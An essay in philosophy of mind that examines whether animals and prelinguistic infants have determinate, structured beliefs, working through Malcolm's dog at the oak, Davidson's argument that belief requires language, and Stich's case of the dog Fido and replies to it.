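# Determinate, structured and mode-of-presentation-sensitive thought in creatures without language

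## What we claim when we say what an animal thinks

People explain what animals and infants do much as they explain what other people do, by saying what they believe and want. The cat scratches at the door because it wants to come in; the infant looks behind the screen because she thinks the toy is there. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such statements can be literally true of a creature without language or are only a convenient way of talking. Much of this disagreement now depends on experiments with animals and with infants too young to speak. How we judge either the arguments or the experiments depends on how much we take such statements to claim.

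Later writers have often returned to an example from "Thoughtless Brutes", Norman Malcolm's 1972 presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and goes up a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, runs on to the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right. Donald Davidson quotes the story in "Rational Animals" (translated into Bosnian as *Racionalne životinje*) to cast doubt on that verdict.

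### Explaining by belief and desire

The remark from the window is shorthand, because a belief about where the cat went doesn't explain the dog's behaviour on its own. A dog that was indifferent to cats, or afraid of them, could have the same belief and stay by the kitchen door. The full explanation adds that this dog wants to catch the cat. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can tell from behaviour what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. So anyone who credits the dog with the belief also credits it with at least one desire.

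Belief and desire belong to a commonsense theory of behaviour, which Stich sets out in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979). The theory identifies a belief or desire by its causes and effects, whatever brain state underlies it. Perception adds and removes beliefs, and inference produces further beliefs from existing ones. Deprivation and pain produce desires, and a desire together with a belief can produce a more specific desire. The chain ends in desires to move the body in particular ways, which cause those movements unless competing desires prevent them.

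Malcolm's dog fits the pattern, as does Stich's own dog Fido, who is after a buried bone. Malcolm's dog sees the cat heading for the oak and comes to believe that the cat went up it. The dog wants to catch the cat, so it wants to get to the oak, and it runs there. The theory also explains the dog's mistake: seeing the cat swerve would have removed the belief, but the dog did not see this, so the belief remained and had its usual effects.

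Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. English usually reports them with a verb and a that-clause. In "the dog thinks that the cat went up the oak", the verb gives the attitude and the clause gives the content, which is what the state represents as being so. Attitude and content can vary separately. A second dog might only hope that the cat went up the oak, and a third might believe that it went over the wall. Some reports have no that-clause, and this analysis is less secure for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example of Jack and Jill seeking water. Some philosophers and linguists read this as Jack and Jill striving that they find water, but the entry notes that such readings are controversial. "The dog wants to catch the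 cat" is easier to rephrase, as "the dog wants it to be the case that it catches the cat".

Malcolm used the word "thought" more narrowly than most people who discuss his dog. He allowed that the dog thinks that the cat went up the oak, but denied that it has the thought that the cat went up the oak. On his account, having the thought takes awareness of one's own awareness, which he agreed requires language. Davidson counts every propositional attitude as a thought, and the dispute about animals is mostly about thoughts in this wider sense.

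### The thing and the way of thinking of it

A that-clause picks out things in the world, but it may also convey how the believer thinks of them. In 1892, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its mode of presentation, the way it presents that thing.

Suppose Anna chats every morning with a man at the bus stop and likes him. She also rents her flat from a landlord whom she knows only from curt emails and believes is unfriendly. The two are the same person, but Anna does not know this. Because she thinks of him in two ways, she can believe that the man at the bus stop is friendly and that her landlord is not, without being irrational or contradicting herself. The two ways of thinking also affect what she does. When she wants to complain about the boiler, she writes an email, and it never occurs to her to mention it at the bus stop.

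"Anna believes that the man at the bus stop is friendly" may be true while "Anna believes that her landlord is friendly" is false on its natural reading, even though the man at the bus stop is her landlord. A belief report is opaque if swapping one phrase for another that picks out the same thing can turn it from true to false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege's explanation is that words inside the that-clause stand for the believer's way of representing the man rather than the man himself. Many philosophers accept that opaque reports are sensitive to modes of presentation but deny that the words change their reference.

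A transparent attribution stays true whenever one name or description of a thing is replaced by another that refers to the same thing. If a friend points to a man across the street and says "Anna thinks he is friendly," you learn which man the belief is about but not how Anna thinks of him. Such reports are common. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a speaker named Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." Smith uses "I" to pick himself out, but Alice cannot pick him out that way. "Opaque" and "transparent" describe reports, not two kinds of belief. A transparent report omits the mode of presentation without implying that there isn't one.

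Suppose that the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden (the substitution is close to Davidson's). On a transparent reading, the sentence "The dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in the garden" is true, provided the original report was true, since it is the same tree. We can make that reading explicit by saying of the oak that the dog thinks the cat went up it. On an opaque reading, the sentence means that the dog thinks of the tree as the oldest one in the garden. That would take some grasp of age and of gardens, which nobody at the window meant to credit the dog with. But the original remark also has an opaque reading, on which the dog thinks of the tree as an oak, and it is far from obvious that the people at the window meant this either.

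The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that everyday talk about animals' beliefs has only transparent force. Stich replies that English has no construction quite as loose as the one Armstrong needs. A transparent report lets us swap one name or description of a thing for another, but it does not let us swap predicates. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class, and the people about to audit it happen to be exactly the people who have watched a giant panda being born in captivity. It does not follow that Jones believes the chairman has watched a panda being born. Similarly, a speaker who says transparently that a dog believes the cat went up the tree stays neutral about how the dog thinks of the cat and the tree, but not about how it thinks of going up. Staying neutral about that as well would take a new idiom, and Stich sketches one on Armstrong's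 behalf.

### Three demands on the dog's thought

At face value, the explanation from the window seems to need a thought that is determinate, structured and sensitive to mode of presentation.

A thought is determinate when some fact rules out rival descriptions of what the creature thinks. The dog's thought must be determinate to some degree, because the dog is wrong about where the cat is, and it could not be wrong unless it thought the cat was up the tree it is barking at and not up the maple. It is less clear how much more determinate the thought has to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* offers rival descriptions of a similar case, for instance that the dog believes a small furry object to be in the tallest object in the yard. Ruling out the maple helps to explain why the dog barks at the oak, but ruling out the description "small furry object" does not obviously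 help to explain anything the dog did.

A structured thought has parts that can occur in other thoughts. The explanation seems to rely on such parts, because the cat that the dog wants to catch has to be the cat that it thinks is up the oak. If the belief and the desire had no element in common, it is hard to see why together they would lead the dog to the oak. Armstrong wrote the form of a dog's belief as R(a,b). In his example the dog believes that its master is at the door, and *a*, *b* and *R* are the dog's concepts of the man, the door and the relation between them. For Malcolm's dog, *a* picks out the cat, *b* the oak, and *R* the relation of having gone up. The same *a* should be available for the thought that the cat is on the wall.

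The dog that runs to the trunk in front of it seems to be moved by a belief about the oak under one mode of presentation, or way of thinking of it, whether or not any English phrase captures that way. Suppose the dog remembered the oak only as the tree where its owner once tied it up, and did not recognise the tree from this side. Then a belief that the cat had gone up that tree would not send the dog to this trunk, just as Anna's annoyance with her landlord does not make her cold to the man at the bus stop.

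These requirements are separate, and a thought could meet one and fail another. Suppose the dog has an inner alarm that comes on only when there is a cat up the tree in front of it, like a car's warning light for low oil pressure. What the alarm indicates may be definite, but no part of it stands for the cat or the tree, so no part could recur in a thought about the cat on the wall. The dog would have a determinate thought without structure. Now suppose it has two such alarms for this situation, one triggered by scent and the other by sight, and that it waits quietly at the first and barks at the second. It would then register the same state of affairs in two ways, though neither alarm has parts.

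Conversely, a thought can have reusable parts but no definite content. The dog might have one element for whatever it is chasing and another for whatever the quarry went up, and use both in many other thoughts, even if no fact settled whether the first stood for cats, small furry animals or anything that runs away. A thought can also be sensitive to mode of presentation without being determinate. The dog might treat the same oak as two things, one seen from the house and one smelt from the lane, and think that the cat is up one and not the other, even if nothing settled whether it was thinking of trees, trunks or places.

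Or suppose the facts do determine that the parts of the dog's thought stand for this particular cat and this particular oak, but the dog never has more than one way of thinking of anything, and that way adds nothing to what it thinks. The dog could then never be in Anna's position. Its thought would be determinate and structured, but any correct name for the tree would do equally well in a report of the thought.

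That last possibility changes how we should understand the question about the oldest tree. If the dog's thought involves modes of presentation, then "the oak" and "the oldest tree in the garden" are rival accounts of what it thinks, and its thought is indeterminate to the extent that nothing decides between them. If its thought involves none, the two phrases are not rivals, since both refer to the right tree and that is all an accurate report requires. So finding the question unanswerable does not yet show that the dog's thought lacks a definite content.

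### Whether it thinks, what it thinks, and whether we can say

Doubts about the remark from the window can take aim at three different things:

1. Does the dog have thoughts at all?
2. If it does, do they have a definite content?
3. If they do, can we find out what the content is and put it into words?

Whether an animal thinks and whether we can say exactly what it thinks are different questions, but they are easy to confuse. Someone who can't say exactly what a dog thinks may conclude that it thinks nothing. *Thoughts Animals Can Think*, a study of how to describe the contents of animals' beliefs, tries to answer one argument of this kind, which it calls the specificity argument. According to that argument, without language, no attribution of content can be precise enough to make sense of the claim that the animal believes anything. The argument needs a further premise to get from the limits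 of our descriptions to the conclusion that the animal has no thoughts. One candidate is the principle that a creature has no thought if we cannot verify what the thought is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle and Colin McGinn both read Davidson as relying on that principle and rejected it, while Davidson denied relying on it.

Others have defended different combinations of answers. Armstrong answered yes to the first two questions and "not yet" to the third. He held that the dog's belief has an exact content, which animal psychologists may need generations to find. The philosopher Jacob Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, also accepts that animals think, but holds that there are limits in principle to our knowledge of what they think, which more research will not remove. One could also answer yes to the first question and only partly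 to the second. For example, a woman who believes that there is a chemist's nearby has a real belief, but there may be no fact about whether "nearby" for her includes a shop 600 metres away.

The third question also has two parts: whether we can know what a dog thinks, and whether we can complete the sentence "the dog thinks that ...". We might be able to do the first without the second, just as someone can know which of two strangers she saw yesterday but have no words that would tell them apart.

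### Content and format

A speaker who uses a that-clause to report what a dog thinks does not claim that there are sentences in the dog's head. The content of a state is different from its format, the kind of vehicle that carries the content. A digital thermometer and a mercury thermometer can both register 20 degrees, one with numerals and the other with the height of a column, so reading 20 degrees off the mercury doesn't imply that there are numerals in the tube. Similarly, the sentence "the cat is up the oak" and a map of the garden with a cat marked at the oak can carry the same information about where the cat is.

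A sentence-like format does not require a spoken language either. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking takes place in a "language of thought", an inner code with its own grammar, which a creature could have without speaking or understanding any public language. This is a hypothesis about the format of thought, so a dog might have such a code even if it could not tell anyone what it thinks.

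Format can nonetheless limit content. A photograph of the cat in the oak has to show it in some posture on some branch, whereas the sentence "the cat is in the oak" leaves both open. According to Beck, animals' thoughts are structured too differently from our language for us to state them precisely, though we can approximate them. He compares the problem to describing the Mona Lisa in words, but he means only that animals do not think in human-like sentences, not that they think in pictures. On his view, the people at the window can be roughly right about what the dog thinks, but no rewording would make them exactly right.

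## Davidson's argument that belief requires language

On Beck's account, the people at the window are roughly right about Malcolm's dog. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that they are wrong, at least if they mean the remark literally, because a creature without language has no beliefs. He argued for this in "Thought and Talk" (1975), "Rational Animals" (1982) and several later essays. By his own count, he gave at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think" before he wrote the 1982 paper.

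In *Rational Animals*, Davidson claims that to have any thought, a creature must be able to express many thoughts and, above all, to interpret the speech and thoughts of others. He does not say that thinking is silent speech, or that each thought needs a sentence to express it. He also does not think that speech comes before thought. *Thought and Talk* opens with how speaking depends on thinking. Someone who says "The candle is out" must intend to use words that are true only if a certain candle is out, and must believe that these words meet that condition. Bar-On (2019), in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, contrasts Davidson with Paul Grice, who held that people need complex thoughts before they can communicate in language. Davidson agrees that speakers need such thoughts, but denies that anyone could have them without being a speaker.

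### What it takes to think about a tree

Davidson's preliminary argument starts from the question about the oldest tree. A transparent report avoids that question, but Davidson replies that it still implies that the dog can pick out the oak somehow, and he asks what way of picking it out would suit a dog. He argues that to think of the oak as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular one of these beliefs is required, but if a creature had hardly any of them, we would have no reason to call its belief a belief about a tree. The same applies to thinking of the cat as a cat.

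This is a form of holism, the view that a belief's place among other beliefs makes it the belief it is. Some of the connections are logical. If someone said that the cat was up the oak and saw no conflict with its being asleep indoors, we would wonder what he meant by "up the oak". So having one belief requires having many others, which must be mostly consistent and, Davidson adds, mostly true.

He then applies this to the dog. Does it believe that trees need water, or that this one will still be here tomorrow? Davidson says that wherever we start, we soon reach beliefs that we have no idea how to test for in a dog, yet without them our original attribution looks doubtful.

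Taken as a point about evidence, this shows at most that we can't justify what we say about the dog. Davidson also makes a stronger claim, that unless a very complex pattern of behaviour really exists there is no thought, and he thinks that only creatures with language show such a pattern. Holism does not support that last step. A dog runs round trees, marks them and shelters under them, and it may wait below for a cat to come down. If beliefs lie behind all this, the dog has a network of beliefs around the oak that differs from ours. It would follow that the dog lacks our concept of a tree, but not that it lacks beliefs. (Stich used a similar argument to question whether such beliefs have a content that we could specify.)

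Davidson himself wrote that these considerations suggest "only that there probably can't be much thought without language", which leaves room for a little. Glock (2000) takes roughly this position in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*. He thinks that animals can have simple thoughts, and that Davidson's points about substitution, concepts and holism help to show how far thought depends on language.

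To rule out even simple thoughts, Davidson has to explain why the dog's many interactions with trees don't amount to beliefs about them. In "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), he points out that mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but denies that this gives them the concept of a cat. He holds that a creature has that concept only if it can make sense of misapplying it by judging that something is a cat when it isn't. The idea of a mistake is also central to his main argument.

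### Why believing might require the concept of belief

Before giving that argument, Davidson answers the objection that we are justified in crediting dogs with beliefs and desires because this lets us explain, and sometimes predict, what they do, and we have no practical alternative. He agrees that we are justified, but says that the attributions could still be false. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning left. With no better explanation available, they might be justified, but they would be wrong. Davidson knows better because he knows that people with such desires and beliefs designed the missile. He concedes that animals are much more like us than missiles are in the range of their behaviour, and that we often have no better explanation of what they do. So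 he needs to identify something that thought requires and that only language can supply.

His candidate is the concept of belief. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

1. A creature that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that any creature with propositional attitudes has language. Roskies accepts that the argument is valid and finds premise 1 plausible, so the dispute is about the other two premises. If both are true, the dog at the oak has no beliefs, desires, hopes or fears, not even simple ones.

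Premise 2 requires only that a believer have some beliefs about beliefs, not that we think about our beliefs whenever we have them. Davidson supports it with an example of surprise. He believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He could lose the belief without being surprised. Surprise, as he understands it, requires him to be aware of a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and so to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He then claims that nobody could have the large stock of beliefs that any belief requires without being open to surprises of this kind.

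Davidson was so confident of the link between surprise and belief that he accepted surprise as a test even for an imaginary creature without language. The philosopher Donald Weiss had described Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth while observers watch through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats a piece of shiny metal and finds, contrary to all his experience, that he still can't hammer it flat. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complains that Weiss's description begs the question, but he agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect on them. Since Arthur has no language, Davidson has to deny that he is surprised, however he looks to the observers.

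That denial rests on premise 3. Davidson defends it by arguing that the concept of belief is the concept of a state that can be true or false, so anyone who has that concept also has the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Telling colours apart, learning from experience and treating new cases like old ones do not show that a creature has this idea, but conversation does. If you and I disagree about whether the cat is in the oak, we must both be thinking of the same cat and the same oak, and assume that there is a fact about where the cat is.

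But this shows only that language is enough for the idea of objective truth. Davidson's argument requires language to be the only way to get that idea. He admits that he does not know how to show this, but adds that he has no idea how else one could get the idea.

Having the concept of belief may also not require having the idea of truth. Butterfill, in *awareness of belief*, imagines Tom, who thinks that it isn't raining and is aware that Molly thinks it is. Philosophers disagree about whether Tom could be aware of both beliefs without being able to understand that one of them is false. Davidson thinks he could not. If Tom could, a creature might have the concept of belief without the idea of objective truth, and Davidson's reasons for tying that idea to language would not apply to it.

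### Two creatures and an object

Davidson offers an analogy instead of a proof. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell the direction of an object but not its distance. Because he can move, he can take a second bearing and find where the two lines cross. He suggests that we get our sense of objectivity from another kind of triangulation, in which two creatures each interact with the same object and language forms the base line between them. As it stands, the analogy does not show that two creatures are needed, because a surveyor can take both bearings herself by walking from one point to another. A dog can likewise circle the oak, look up into it and sniff the trunk.

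In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson gives a further reason why a second creature is needed. A dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings could be responding to the bell, to the vibrating air near its ears, or to the activity in its nerves. The same vibrations without a bell would also make it salivate, so the nearest cause seems to be the best candidate. Davidson answers that we call the bell the stimulus because we naturally group ringings together and also find the dog's salivations alike. Similarly, when a child learns to say "table", tables seem alike to her and to us, and her utterances seem alike to us. The stimulus is where the line from the child to the table meets the line from us to the table. Davidson says that without a second creature there is no answer to what the first is responding to, and he insists that he is not describing a way of finding out.

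If this argument works, it shows that a creature that has always been alone does not respond to anything definite. It does not show that a creature needs language, since a dog raised with people or other dogs has company. It may not even show that a creature needs company to respond to something definite. When a dog approaches the oak from different sides, by sight one day and by smell the next, the stimulation of its eyes and nose varies, but the oak is common to all these encounters. Davidson would reply that a solitary creature's responses, however complex, cannot settle whether it is reacting to something at a distance or to events on its own skin. But he doesn't explain why such variation could not settle this.

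Triangulation also has to explain how a creature gets the idea of a mistake. Murphy's teaching notes on Davidson illustrate this with a small species of monkey that screams at lions. Two monkeys come to respond to each other's screams as they would to a lion. One day, in poor light, a lion appears and one monkey responds to it as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now sees an example of a wrong response. A monkey on its own could make the same error and suffer for it, but according to the notes it could never realise that it had given the wrong signal.

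The monkeys in the example can't speak, though, and Davidson agrees that triangulation isn't sufficient for thought. He finds it in schools of fish, and in real monkeys with different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, but he credits none of them with beliefs. He thinks creatures can use triangulation to form judgements only once they can communicate propositional contents to each other. But that assumes what he set out to show, that only language can supply the idea of objective truth. Roskies objects that nothing about triangulation requires language rather than some other joint activity. She also argues that triangulation cannot be the source of the idea of an external world, since I must already take you to be part of that world before I can triangulate with you.

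### Testing the premises on children and animals

Roskies's main criticism is that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that no single meaning makes both disputed premises true.

On the most demanding meaning, a child has the concept of belief when she can pass the false-belief test, which typically asks her to predict that someone will look for a toy where he left it, not where another person put it while he was out. Most developmental psychologists think that children pass at about four. Yet two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs. If they do, they have them before they have the concept, and premise 2 is false. Some researchers, including Onishi and Baillargeon in 2005, claim to have found an understanding of false belief in infants who cannot yet talk, using tests that don't depend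 on speech. If they are right, the concept doesn't require language, and premise 3 is false. So on this meaning one of the premises is false, whichever side is right about infants.

Davidson thought that a child's first words express no thoughts, and compared them to the noise of a mouse trained to say "cheese". He admitted that we have no good vocabulary for what goes on in the child's head at that stage, since our words suit either mindless nature or full-blown thought. This view might be acceptable for a one-year-old with a few words, but it is hard to extend to a three-year-old who answers questions and argues. His better reply is that he never had the demanding meaning in mind. Someone can grasp that she might be wrong without being able to predict what another person will do because of a mistake, and Roskies agrees that nothing in Davidson's writings commits him to the false-belief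 test.

Roskies thinks it more likely that Davidson meant only an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. She then uses his remarks about surprise to argue against him. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed infants as young as five months a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with another toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if only one toy was there than if both were. Researchers have found similar effects in other primates. Roskies takes the longer looking to be a sign of surprise. She concludes that surprise does not require language, and that if surprise shows possession of the concept of belief, that concept doesn't require language either.

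This seems too quick. Davidson distinguished being surprised from being merely startled, and held that surprise includes the thought that one's earlier belief was false. An infant might look longer just because the scene doesn't match what she expected. That requires a stored expectation and a way of comparing it with what she sees, but she need not think of the expectation as something she had and got wrong. Roskies herself suggests that the child need only compare an image with the scene and give priority to the scene. But nobody credits a self-service till with the concept of belief, although it does something similar when it weighs the shopping and stops because the weight is wrong.

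The same point also weakens Davidson's case for premise 2. When he finds his pocket empty, he may be surprised about the pocket without thinking about his former belief. If that counts as surprise, perhaps every creature with beliefs can have it, but it does not require the concept of belief. If surprise must include a thought about the former belief, it does require the concept, but Davidson gives no independent reason for his claim that every creature with beliefs must be capable of it.

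On a meaning between these two, having the concept of belief is being able to attribute representational states to oneself or others. Roskies cites experiments in which subordinate primates went for food near a dominant animal only when the dominant animal could not see the food. She takes these to show that animals without language can attribute some such states. She allows that attributing beliefs in particular might require language, and finds no compelling evidence that animals do it. But it is unclear why a creature would need this ability to have beliefs, since thinking about one's beliefs seems to presuppose having some. Pompe-Alama (2015), in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, similarly distinguishes needing the concept of belief to recognise a state of one's own as a belief, which one may, from needing the concept to have the belief.

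### A defence of Davidson

Roskies concludes that the argument equivocates. A defender of Davidson can try to avoid this by using "the concept of belief" in one sense throughout, so that having the concept means grasping that things may not be as one takes them to be. A three-year-old who says "I thought it was a dog, but it's a cat" seems to grasp this, even if she would fail the false-belief test. Looking longer when a toy is missing does not show that a creature grasps it.

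There is also some reason to think that belief requires an awareness that one could be wrong. To believe that the cat is up the oak is to take it to be true that the cat is there, and it is hard to see how someone could take something to be true with no idea that it might be false. Being corrected by experience doesn't seem to be enough to provide that idea. In "Seeing Through Language", Davidson compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The training changes what happens next time, but it does not by itself teach the child or the dog that what they did before was incorrect.

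Suppose we accept this and also grant, without proof, that only language gives a creature the idea of error. The argument would then show that only creatures with language make judgements, in the sense of taking something to be true while understanding that it may not be. But the people at the window need only claim that the dog is in a state with the usual causes and effects of a belief. We can call that state false because the cat is up the maple, even if the dog has no idea of falsity. If Davidson wants to keep the word "belief" for judgements, the people at the window can use another word for the dog's state, and their explanation of why it ran to the oak will still be right.

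Davidson would point out that a missile also has a state that guides it towards a target and changes with the input, and ask why the dog's state counts as a belief if the missile's doesn't. That is a fair challenge, but he had already mentioned one large difference, which is that animals behave in a much wider range of ways. Neither his argument from surprise nor his argument from triangulation explains why no range of behaviour could be enough for belief without language.

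### Denying that animals think, or doubting that we could know

Couto argued in 2022 that Davidson shows only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks, and that he was never trying to show that animals lack thoughts. On this reading, we can still say that the dog believes the cat is up the oak because it helps us predict what the dog will do, but that is our only justification, and it would equally justify attributing a "belief" to a missile. With creatures that speak, we can tell acting for a reason from merely being disposed to behave in a certain way.

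Some of Davidson's remarks fit Couto's reading well. In *Thought and Talk* he says that without behaviour we can interpret as speech, the evidence won't justify the fine distinctions we usually draw between thoughts. In another essay he says of monkeys that respond to danger with a cry that he is not arguing that they lack intentions or beliefs. Couto also relies on his remark in "Rational Animals" that there probably can't be much thought without language, but Davidson was there summing up the preliminary considerations about substitution and holism, before he gave his main argument. Elsewhere in that essay he says that we can keep explaining speechless creatures' behaviour by their attitudes while recognising that they "do not actually have" them. In "The Emergence of Thought" he says outright that dogs do not have beliefs. Couto's reading is therefore hard to accept as an account of what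 Davidson thought.

The sceptical conclusion might still be the most that Davidson's arguments support. It is much weaker than his claim that belief requires language, since it is compatible with the dog's having plenty of beliefs. Pompe-Alama similarly asks whether our inability to know how animals represent the world shows that they represent it differently from us.

Couto acknowledges that even the weaker conclusion has a problem, because people's behaviour can also be interpreted in more than one way. Davidson gives the example of someone pulling on both ends of a piece of string. She may want to move the string in opposite directions, or to see which hand will win. If she tells us that she wants to break it, that helps, but we have to interpret her words too, and Davidson holds that some indeterminacy always remains. If indeterminacy were enough for scepticism about the dog, we would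 have to be sceptics about her as well. Couto replies that language introduces standards of correctness, which let us treat her as having reasons. But the argument was supposed to settle whether a creature could have reasons without language.

Evidence also doesn't have to be conclusive to count. Roskies gives the example of a rash, which is evidence of Lyme disease even though some people with the disease have no rash and many rashes have other causes. In the same way, the dog's barking at the foot of the oak could be evidence of a belief, and its behaviour when the cat reappears in the maple could add to that evidence. The sceptic has a stronger case about exactly what the dog believes, because we usually find out which of two closely related things a person believes by asking them.

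## Whether a thought we cannot put into words has a definite content

Stich's dog Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. We would naturally say he believes that there is a meaty bone buried there. In "Do Animals Have Beliefs?", Stich makes the best case he can that Fido has such beliefs, then the best case that Fido has none, and concludes that the question has no answer. His difficulty is with the words that follow "believes that", whereas Davidson argues that animals like Fido lack an ability every believer needs.

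### What Fido doesn't know about bones

The case for saying that dogs have beliefs if people do is that we have similar reasons for explaining the behaviour of both by beliefs and desires. A man sees his wife put some beer in the fridge and, hours later, while eating salty crisps, goes and gets one. Nobody has a serious alternative to the explanation that he wanted a beer and believed there was one in the fridge. The same is true of a dog in a similar story about food that dogs like. A future theory might explain behaviour without beliefs. But dogs and people share an evolutionary history and behave alike in many ways, so Stich thinks it would be remarkable if such a theory worked for dogs and could not be adapted to people.

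The case against definite content starts from how little Fido knows. He does not know where bones come from or what they do in a body, and he would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He would chew a plastic fake covered in flavoured soya protein, and nothing we could do would count as explaining the difference to him. We would not credit a person this ignorant with any belief about bones. The same goes for meat, yards and burying, so we cannot attribute any part of the belief we started with to Fido, and other attributions fail too. Yet it seems absurd to explain his digging by what he believes if we cannot say what that is.

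### Armstrong's proposal and the list of properties

Armstrong's solution was to say that our remarks about dogs have only transparent force. Stich first objects that English has no report loose enough for this, but he admits that the objection is superficial because Armstrong could introduce a new verb. Stich defines one for him, "believes\*". A report that Fido believes\* something is true if we could turn it into a true opaque report by replacing its names with others for the same things, and its predicate with another that applies to the same, or nearly the same, things.

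So a report using the new verb is true only if some opaque report is also true. Armstrong expected animal psychologists to find that opaque report eventually. Stich's deeper objection is that nothing they could discover about Fido would help them find it.

Suppose Fido will do all his tricks for a bone but scorns dog biscuits and table scraps. Stich grants, for the sake of argument, that being able to tell bones from other things is enough for having a concept of some kind. Fido's concept differs from ours, since he ignores some real bones and accepts some fakes. Suppose also that psychologists spend years finding out what triggers his bone-recogniser. They find that it responds to a complicated range of shapes, several combinations of surface molecules that give the right taste and smell, and probably texture, hardness and colour too. They end up with a list of properties, P1 to Pn, and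 Fido shows his bone-recognising behaviour when and only when an object has all of them.

The psychologists now put a bone that fits the list in front of Fido, and he tenses with anticipation. By the earlier argument, he does not believe that there is a bone in front of him. He is even less likely to believe that there is an object in front of him which is P1, P2, and so on up to Pn, because nobody could believe that without knowing a good deal of geometry and organic chemistry. The psychologists know exactly which objects fall under Fido's concept, but they still have no sentence that expresses what he believes.

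According to Stich, we are comfortable giving a belief a specific content only when the believer's related beliefs largely match our own. This is close to Davidson's holism, except that Davidson requires the background beliefs to be true rather than shared. More research on Fido would only show us more precisely how much his beliefs differ from ours.

Armstrong could have given a better reply than the one Stich wrote for him. In Armstrong's account of the dog's belief, the letters stand for the dog's own concepts. Stich's definition replaces these concepts with expressions, so it requires that words exist for an opaque report. If we put the concepts back, the remark about Fido requires only that he have some concept that applies to roughly the things we call bones, and the psychologists may well have found that he does. Armstrong could then still hold that Fido has the belief, though he would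 have to give up hope of one day stating exactly what Fido believes.

The list also has a problem unrelated to its wording. It includes anything that sets off Fido's recogniser, so a good enough soya fake satisfies it. If the list gives the extension of his concept, Fido makes no mistake when he digs up the fake and chews it, and he could never misidentify anything at close quarters. If he does make a mistake, the list is wrong about what his concept applies to. The psychologists have not settled whether he is mistaken, and this bears directly on whether his thought has a definite content.

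### Why Stich leaves the question open

Stich argues that our inability to say what Fido believes does not show that Fido has no beliefs. A scientist of the distant future may explain to her students a theory unlike anything we know, and some ancient people had a picture of the world very far from ours. We may be unable to state what these people believe, but it would be perverse to say that they believe nothing.

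He thinks the trouble arises because we conceive of beliefs both as states that interact with perception, desire and one another in certain ways and as states with a content we can express. The beliefs of people like us fit both conceptions, so we never have to choose between them. Fido has states that interact in the right ways, but we can't express their content.

If we count Fido's states as beliefs, we must accept beliefs that we cannot report with a that-clause. Stich adds that we would have no obvious account of when such beliefs are true. It would then be hard to call Fido's inferences rational, because good inferences mostly lead from truths to truths. But if we refuse to count them as beliefs, whether someone has a belief will depend on how closely the rest of her beliefs resemble ours. No serious science of behaviour could use a notion like that, even for people. On whether animals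 have beliefs, Stich paraphrases his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." According to Stich, our ordinary concept of belief does not settle which of the two features a belief can do without. He thinks a scientific psychology should drop content first, but that would change the concept.

The two options seem less evenly matched than this suggests. Suppose someone dug up the bone overnight. Fido's belief is now false whether we describe it as the belief that a bone is buried there, or some food, or a thing with the properties on the list. The choice of description affects whether the belief is true in odd cases such as the soya fake, but not when the hole is empty. So a belief can be clearly false under some conditions even if no sentence captures its content exactly, and counting Fido's states as beliefs has fewer drawbacks than Stich supposed.

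### Replies from Carruthers, Starzak and Newen, and Glock

The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects the demand that a thought be expressible in a that-clause. To state a thought this way, the speaker has to be able to think it, and Carruthers sees no reason why somebody else must be able to think every thought. Einstein may have had thoughts so sophisticated that nobody else was capable of them, and they would still have been thoughts. We can also describe a thought from outside. When an ape fishes for termites, we know that she believes of the termites that they are in the mound, and that she wants to eat them, even though we don't know how she conceives of them. Careful experiments can then map the boundaries of her concepts.

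Einstein could presumably have expressed his thoughts to himself, so the comparison with him shows that a thought need not be shareable, but not that there can be thoughts nobody can express. Even so, the burden of proof seems to be on anyone who says there can't be such thoughts. If descriptions from outside are acceptable, the list of properties succeeds, because it gives us a great deal of information about Fido's belief without expressing it.

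Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, divide the case against animal beliefs into two premises. The first is that we are justified in saying that animals have beliefs only if we are justified in attributing specific beliefs to them, and the second is that we are never justified in attributing specific beliefs to them. They read Davidson as arguing that animals have no beliefs, and Stich as arguing that we could never have good reason to think they do. This reading of Stich fits what he says about the list but fits his conclusion less well, since he insists that whether animals have beliefs would remain an open question even if we knew all the facts about them.

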